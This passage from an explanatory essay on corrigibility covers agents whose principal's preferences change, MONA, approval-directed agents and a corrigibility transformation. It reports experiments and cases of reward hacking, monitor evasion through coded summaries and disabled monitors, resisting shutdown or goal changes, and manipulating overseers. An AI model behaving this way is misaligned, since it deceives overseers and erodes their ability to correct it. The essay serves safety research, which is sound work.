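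Commands to ignore later commands are a harder case, such as when Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The post leaves open whether obeying such a command is corrigible. Harms thinks corrigible agents should ultimately obey commands that predictably disempower the principal. This is hard to reconcile with the post's conclusion, because a principal who permanently binds her agent can no longer correct it. A decision-time score avoids the conflict because it depends on whether Alice, at the time of each request, still wants the agent to enforce her earlier command.

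Harms also asks whether an agent should give any weight to a command it strongly expects but hasn't yet received. Under a decision-time score, such a command counts only as far as the principal wants the agent to anticipate her. Mara might be glad if the agent delayed a purchase she was likely to cancel, but she might also want it to do what she had asked.

### Narrow and wide windows

Harms first tried a formula that weights every time step equally, but found serious problems with it. If the principal ordered the agent to turn everything into paperclips, that order would keep its influence however often she took it back. The agent might also refuse to shut down, because shutting down would deprive the principal's later selves of a useful servant. Permanent commands might have one advantage, since a principal who developed a brain tumour couldn't undo an earlier command to make the world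 good.

He then suggested concentrating the weight on the present. An agent has to work out what time it is from clocks and memories, so it can weight each step by the probability that it is at that step now. Harms applied these weights to a measure of corrigibility. Applied to decision-time scores instead, they give

$$\sum_k p_k\,S_k(\pi)$$

where $p_k$ is the agent's probability that the present step is $k$, and $S_k$ rates the plan by the principal's preferences at that step. An agent with an accurate clock puts nearly all the weight on one step, while one that is less sure of the time spreads it over neighbouring steps.

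Harms thought a little smoothing might make the agent check with its principal, though he labelled this wishful thinking. *Open Corrigibility Questions* asks how uncertain the agent should be about the time. Harms also suggests using a narrow window for empowering the principal and a wider one for penalising manipulation. The agent would then act mainly for Mara as she is today but still have a reason not to manipulate her tomorrow.

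A wider window makes the agent steadier but slower to respond. Suppose Mara names a fruit every day, with a 20% chance each time of naming the wrong one. The agent orders whichever fruit she named most often over the last few days, including today.

| Days in the window | Chance of a wrong order while her preference is stable | Chance of a wrong order on the day it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
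| 3 | 10% | 70% |
| 5 | 6% | 85% |
| 7 | 3% | 92% |

A three-day window makes fewer mistakes overall than a one-day window only if Mara's real changes of mind are more than about eight days apart. The longer window would also be dangerous when she tells the agent to stop, because two earlier days of "carry on" would outweigh the new command. A designer could avoid this by letting a single request stop the agent and requiring several requests before it starts anything irreversible. If Mara likes to wait overnight before making large purchases, that wish is part of her decision-time preferences, and the agent can wait without giving any weight to her earlier preferences.

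A group needs a window of time for its decision even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose five people vote in turn, and four choose option A before the last chooses option B. An agent that treats each vote as a new command will pick B, but it would have picked A if they had voted in the opposite order. The agent should treat the five votes as one decision, regardless of their order, and let a later vote by the whole group override the result.

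### Averaging over past and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) considers how people should choose when their values will change. For example, someone who wants to remain child-free may expect to value parenthood once she is a parent. Pettigrew argues that she should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values.

His solution is a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves. In the notation used here, a history is worth

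$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,V(h;\theta_k)$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. Pettigrew combines this average with the person's current beliefs about what will happen.

One objection is that the result can depend on how finely she divides the possible states of the world. For example, Tuesday's Mara might rate "apples" low partly because she thinks the crop is bruised, so averaging her rating with Monday's would mix her belief with her taste. Pettigrew replies that she should average over states that specify everything any of her selves cares about, in this case whether the apples are bruised. A history $h$ includes everything that happens, so it already specifies these details.

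In the fruit order, suppose that Monday's and Tuesday's ratings share a scale and that Tuesday's have weight $w$. Paying the apple supplier and buying apples is worth $7-6w$, and waiting for oranges is worth $2+6w$, so the agent chooses oranges if $w$ is above 5/12. If it uses the same weights on both days, it is dynamically consistent even though Mara's preferences change, because it still counts Monday's preferences on Tuesday. At $w = 0.4$, it would therefore buy apples while Mara was asking for oranges.

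### Getting a paperclip maker to accept a new goal

Goldstein applies Pettigrew's approach to an AI whose designers want to change its goal. The AI values each paperclip at 1 point and has made 500. It can keep this goal and make 500 more, or it can let people give it a new goal, under which each staple is worth 10 points, and make 500 staples.

| Choice | Value by the present goal | Value by the later goal | Average with equal weights |
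|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the staple goal | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An AI that uses only its present goal refuses the change. If it gives weight $w$ to the later goal, accepting is worth $500 + 4{,}500w$, so it accepts when $w$ is above 1/9. At a weight of 0.05, accepting is worth only 725, so the AI resists.

According to Goldstein, this approach works only if the AI trusts people to install the goal they promise and that goal offers it more value for similar work. He suggests starting AIs with fairly "dull" goals to leave room for better offers later.

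The second condition greatly limits which goals the AI will accept. If a staple were worth 1 point, accepting would be worth 500 at any weight, so the AI would refuse. The result has to be worth more than 1,000 under the new goal before any weight can make the AI accept. Even a request to shut down would have to come with a goal that gave being off a very high value.

The number of points per staple is also partly arbitrary. An AI that makes as many staples as it can will behave the same way whether each is worth 1 point or 10. Yet with equal weights, this choice of scale determines whether the paperclip maker accepts the goal.

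### How the reason to influence returns

With equal weights, the paperclip maker gains 1,750 points by getting the staple goal, so it has a reason to seek the change as well as accept it. Goldstein acknowledges this problem. Instead of making paperclips, the AI might spend its time trying to raise its own reward to 10 points per paperclip. If researchers were the only ones who could change its goal, it would have a reason to manipulate them.

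The same thing happens if the average covers Mara's preferences instead of the AI's goals. With weight $w$ on her later preferences, the value of an end state is

$$(1-w)\,U(s_T;\theta_t) + w\,U(s_T;\theta_T) = U(s_T;\theta_t) + w\,[U(s_T;\theta_T) - U(s_T;\theta_t)]$$

The last term is $w$ times the shift term, which a decision-time score removes and a future-time score includes in full.

A small weight $w$ on Mara's later preferences still leaves her protected in the original bakery example. Over the whole history, persuading her was worth −1 by her decision-time preferences and 10 by her later ones, while working openly was worth 8 by both, so persuasion wins only if $w$ is above 9/11, or about 0.82. But if the agent could make her later value that history at 100, persuasion would win with a weight of 0.09. If there is no limit to how highly the agent can make her value it, no fixed positive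 weight protects her.

In a passage that Goldstein quotes, Pettigrew notes a similar problem for people. Weighting a person's selves equally might require her to choose whichever career would best shape her values to fit it. He suggests giving less weight to future selves whose values are further from her present ones. This helps against a sudden change in values, but it helps less against gradual influence if the agent measures distance from the principal's latest preferences at each decision, because each new self is then close to the one before.

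### Tuning the weight and charging for effort

Goldstein uses Pettigrew's suggestion to find the weight at which the paperclip maker has no reason either to seek or to resist the new goal. If the new goal values the result at $X$, the weight on it should be

$$w = \frac{500}{X-500}$$

This is 1/9 for the staple goal, and about 1/99 if each staple is worth 100 points.

A small change in the offer upsets this balance. With the weight fixed at 1/9, an offer of 9 points per staple is worth about 944, so the AI resists. An offer of 11 is worth about 1,056, so the AI has a reason to seek it. The designers therefore need to adjust the weight for every goal they might offer. Goldstein considers his approach more general than the earlier indifference method, which needs separate adjustments for each new goal. But his approach loses much of this advantage once it includes the precise weights that prevent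 manipulation. The formula also gives no usable weight if $X$ is below 1,000, because $w$ would have to be greater than 1.

His other proposal is to count future goals only when the AI is considering actions that take little effort. The AI could measure effort by the amount of computation an action uses. For other actions, it would use its present goal alone. People could then make it easy for the AI to change its goal in the ways they wanted and hard to change it in other ways. For example, accepting a new goal that researchers offered would take little effort, while manipulating them into offering it would take a lot.

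But a long campaign can consist of many easy steps. Goldstein recognises that the AI might then value the steps differently from the campaign as a whole. He suggests setting an effort limit for each step and making the campaign's limit the sum of these. This makes the two valuations consistent, but the AI could still carry out a campaign whose steps all stay within their limits, since the campaign would also stay within the total. He expects the penalty on overly attractive goals to make such gradual manipulation not worthwhile. Preventing it would depend more on that penalty as AIs became better at persuasion, because each step would take them less effort.

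Goldstein also assumes that once the AI has changed its goal, it gives no weight to the old one. Otherwise, its past goals would always limit how far people could change it. This keeps the AI open to correction, but without the consistency that fixed weights provided in the fruit order.

### Whether a future self should have a say

The best reason for counting future selves is that the present self may treat them badly. Suppose Mara wants to sign a twenty-year lease on a shop that she will predictably hate after five years. If she cares today about how she will feel then, a decision-time score already reflects that, and it may rank plans exactly as an average would. If she doesn't care, her later misery counts only where it affects something else she values now, though Pettigrew's average can still give her later self some weight.

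However, influence can produce the approval that the average counts. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worried that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed their values. Pettigrew uses his averaging approach to look for a better test of when a nudge is legitimate. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) notes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

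Averaging is also more troubling when an agent does it for someone else. Mara makes her own decision if she weighs her present and future selves and turns down the lease. But if the agent refuses to sign because it predicts that a future Mara would object, it overrules the present Mara, the only one who can speak for herself, and its prediction of who she will become may be wrong.

The agent can still tell her that people in her position often regret such leases, and ask whether she would like a break clause after five years. If she still wants the lease after hearing this, a corrigible agent should sign it.

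## Training methods that approximate a decision-time score

So far, Mara's agent has calculated a score for each plan and carried out the one with the highest score. Developers rarely build AI systems this way today. Instead, they train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. They use the reward formula to score the network's behaviour during training, but the finished network may not contain the formula or use it to choose plans.

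For this reason, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) rates each proposal separately on outer alignment (whether the training objective is good) and inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that objective).

An agent can easily mislearn a decision-time score. Suppose developers train it only with people whose preferences stay the same throughout each training session. A network that scores plans by a person's current preferences would behave identically to one that uses her preferences from the start of the session. Both would earn the same reward, so training would not favour either one, and the difference would appear only after release, when somebody changed her mind.

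The methods below change what training rewards, so they mainly help with outer alignment.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an early version of the idea in 2014. His agent, Arthur, has an overseer called Hugh. At each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital, a website about AI alignment, uses the term "act-based agents" for this design and others that serve people's short-term preferences about what the agent does.

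Arthur doesn't need long-term goals of his own, because Hugh can give a dull first step a high rating if he sees where it leads. But Arthur will take an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Hugh's ratings have to show how much better one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he knows that Hugh can tell whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.999 when the bridge is safe, because it takes only a few minutes longer, Arthur takes the detour.

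Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be fairly mild. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would do lacklustre work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work hard against its users and hide the problem. Arthur would also accept a new overseer or a new way of making decisions if Hugh approved of the change.

Hugh's approval can still differ from his decision-time preferences. Thinking about an action at length might change his priorities, so the rating could reflect preferences he doesn't hold yet. Christiano worried about this and thought Hugh's answer after a few hours at his desk would be safer than his answer after a very long time.

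In a version that learns from examples, Hugh may enter his rating after Arthur has acted. Christiano thought Arthur would merely predict these ratings without trying to manipulate them. But if Arthur predicts how Hugh will rate an action after living with its effects, actions that win Hugh over will get high ratings, as they would under a future-time score.

Hugh also has to be clever enough to judge Arthur's options. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* suggests that a weak agent could oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for longer, and that the smarter agent could then oversee the next.

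### Taking the foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

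where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA removes the sum and trains the agent to maximise

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Rewards from later steps never reinforce actions taken at earlier steps.

The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. For example, the agent might disable a sensor and then exploit the missing measurements. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, because a step that only sets up a later trick earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks that step is useful.

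The following invented example shows what this protection costs. An agent chooses the first step of a project.

| First step | Total reward the agent would collect | True value of the result | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Brilliant but baffling | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Sets up a cheat | 12 | −5 | 1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the cheat, while MONA favours the familiar step, which is 11 points better than the cheat but 4 points worse than the baffling step. If no cheat were possible, using MONA would lose 4 points for no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it looked like a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game, so an agent that depended on their approval would probably never have learned it.

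The loss comes from the overseer's limited foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would achieve from the next state, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, and is therefore optimal if the expert is.

The MONA paper also uses causal influence diagrams, as Everitt and colleagues did, to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its current approval, so it may mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. MONA therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy within a single answer.

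### What happened in the MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two of these used language models (versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash), and in those two, both methods received the same rewards.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

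In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

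MONA reached about that limit, but the ordinary agent exceeded it. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and to read the tone of its own summaries. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, much as a process term would, but it almost never detected the coded summaries.

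The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole. The episode is meant to end after one box, and a camera ends it when it detects a box going in, so an agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while a MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box and stopped. Adding noise to the approval made the MONA agent less reliable, and without any approval it had to plan further ahead to do the task.

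The researchers also started one agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior, so the method doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering it.

The benefit depends on approving each step before seeing its results. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the other model to the decisions that earned the reward. An overseer who rates a step by its results can therefore approve a trick without understanding it.

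*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast, then replaced perfect approval with approval from a learned model. In its small pilot runs, the best calibrated version never blocked the camera, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, because an agent that rarely manages to push one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two.

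MONA removes a reward for long-term tricks, but the trained network may still perform them. Farquhar and colleagues note that a trick's first step might look good by itself, and that a model could have acquired a character that favours tricks from other training. They intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can't reliably judge, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could still catch and correct.

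### A goal that accepts its own replacement

MONA does not determine whether an agent will let people change its goal later. Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns nearly any goal into one that gives an agent no reason to resist updates sent through designated channels.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an example in which an agent must cross a tile to reach its target. The tile may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. An ordinary agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

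The transformation first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. Every action $a$ now has a version $a_0$ that refuses updates and a version $a_1$ that accepts them. Because the agent can refuse updates without penalty, walking to the button only wastes time.

The agent then predicts $Q_G(s,a_0)$, the total reward it would earn under its original goal $G$ if it took the action, refused any update and went on pursuing $G$. It receives this prediction as its reward whether it actually refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

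$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta \times \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it accepts}\\0 & \text{if it refuses}\end{cases}$$

Finally, the agent pursues this reward myopically, with no weight on later rewards. All its foresight is in the prediction.

As an invented example, suppose the direct route is worth 20 if the agent reaches the target and the route past the button is worth 16. The tile triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time, and $\delta$ is 1.

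| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Go directly, accept | 2 | 21 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 16 | 16 |
| Press the button first, accept | 16 | 17 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown if asked. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, so it gains nothing by triggering a request.

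### The conditions behind the guarantee

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first request for an update, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. If updates have no effect, no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal. The agent also has no reason to stop people from interrupting it partway through an action. It receives the reward after selecting an action but before acting, so changing its own goal can't increase the reward for that action.

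These results depend on several assumptions. The agent's original goal must not include keeping that goal for its own sake. An action must also have the same effects whichever goal the agent has, apart from effects on the goal itself. The second assumption fails if people treat a corrigible agent differently, though Hudson expects that they would usually treat it better.

Blocking an update must have at least a small downside for the agent, because the transformation gives it no reason to avoid blocking when there is none. The agent might also block an update by accident. An extension of the method covers any new agents the agent creates, but it assumes designers know which actions would create an incorrigible one.

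In Mara's fruit order, the transformation would produce the same waste as TI-ignoring planning. If her Monday preferences are the original goal, the agent predicts its reward as if it would refuse Tuesday's update, so it pays the apple supplier's fee. It then accepts the update and buys oranges.

### How Hudson tested the transformation

Hudson compared five ways of training small neural networks on two grids. One was a shutdown grid that resembled the example above, with a second tile whose shutdown requests came through an unapproved channel. On the other, the agent collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a new policy that collected only ripe fruit. The table gives the share of test runs in which the agent accepted an update.

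| Training method | Shutdown grid | New fruit goal, plentiful fruit | New fruit goal, scarce fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Small reward for updates | 6.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Large reward for updates | 9.4% | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 30.0% | 64.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 97.7% | 95.0% |

The tile requested a shutdown only 90% of the time, so 89.1% is close to the maximum. Agents that couldn't refuse learned other ways to avoid supervision and updates. On the shutdown grid, 62.5% of them pressed the button that disabled the approved channel. With plentiful fruit, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, while the standard agents picked 7.82.

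Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming problems that they could solve only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that another model would monitor their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time on average. With a prompt based on the transformation, this fell to 1.0%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%, but the models still cheated on about 92% of the problems.

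This is much weaker evidence than the grid results. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". Simply following that instruction would produce most of the improvement. The comparison prompts told the models to avoid getting caught, and none simply told them to leave the monitor on. Hudson didn't train any of these models on the transformed reward, but suggests doing so as a next step.

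### What each method leaves out

A decision-time score covers the whole plan and uses the principal's current preferences. Each of these methods keeps only part of that.

| Method | What receives a rating | Whose judgement sets it | How the later course of the plan counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | One action | The overseer's, as the agent predicts it after long thought | As far as the overseer would foresee it |
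| MONA | One step | The overseer's, plus an immediate reward | As far as the overseer foresees it |
| Corrigibility transformation | One action, with the choice to accept or refuse updates | The agent's own prediction, using its original goal | In full, but as if the agent would refuse every update |

An approval-directed agent comes closest to scoring plans at decision time, since it can predict Hugh's approval anew at every step. MONA collects its ratings during training. If the overseer changes her mind after release, the network will keep acting on her earlier ratings unless it has learned to respond to her current wishes or the developers retrain it. Approval given at each step can therefore still produce something like a frozen score.

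The corrigibility transformation doesn't depend on a person foreseeing the plan's results, so it could allow a step like Move 37. But it doesn't determine whose preferences the original goal represents. Designers could supply a decision-time score as that goal and replace it whenever the principal's preferences changed. The transformation would remove the agent's reasons to block the replacement, but the score would already have to include any preference about being locked out or persuaded.

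Byrnes's planner rates outcome and process separately. An overseer who uses MONA can include both in one rating, but the agent learns only the total. If she gives a step a score of 6, the agent can't tell whether she thought it was moderately useful, or very useful but rather underhanded.

### A test with preferences that change

None of these experiments tests a full decision-time score with preferences that change between decisions. Hudson's fruit grid comes closest, because an update changes the goal partway through. However, the update replaces the agent's policy with one prepared in advance, so the agent doesn't make a new plan using a person's new preferences. The grid also contains nobody for the agent to persuade.

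A fuller test could use a simulated customer who orders fruit twice and whose tastes the researchers know exactly. In some runs, her taste would change by itself between the orders. In others, the agent could with little effort persuade her to love whichever fruit was easiest to supply, or prevent a change that was about to happen. If she can get fruit only through the agent, different scores should lead to different behaviour.

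| Score | Her taste changes by itself | The agent can persuade her | The agent can prevent a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-time | Supplies the new fruit | Persuades her | Prevents it if her old taste is easier to satisfy |
| Frozen | Supplies the old fruit | Has no reason to | Has no reason to |
| Refreshed, outcomes only, TI-ignoring | Supplies the new fruit | Has no reason to | Has no reason to |
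| Refreshed, outcomes only, TI-considering | Supplies the new fruit | Has no reason to | Prevents it |
| Refreshed, with a process term, TI-considering | Supplies the new fruit | Has no reason to | Leaves her alone if she minds interference enough |

The agents would need the same information about the customer and the same amount of training, so that only the score and the method of planning differed. On a small grid, the researchers could first calculate the best plans exactly and check that each score favours what the table predicts. They could then train networks on the same scores and see whether the networks' behaviour matched those plans. A mismatch would suggest a problem with the training rather than the score.

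The trained networks would also have to be tested on preference changes that weren't in their training data. A network trained only on customers who switch from apples to oranges might learn to always deliver oranges on the second day. If it also delivers pears to a customer who has just started to prefer them, it is more likely to be using her current preference.

The simulated customer should also give wrong answers sometimes, perhaps 6 to 20% of the time, the rate Keswani and colleagues found in people. Otherwise the test wouldn't show whether an agent mistakes a slip for a change of mind.

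To test the process term, the researchers would need to vary how much the customer minds interference. An agent that never interferes may just have learned a habit. But if an agent prevents a change when she hardly minds interference and not when she minds it a lot, its behaviour depends on her preferences about the process.
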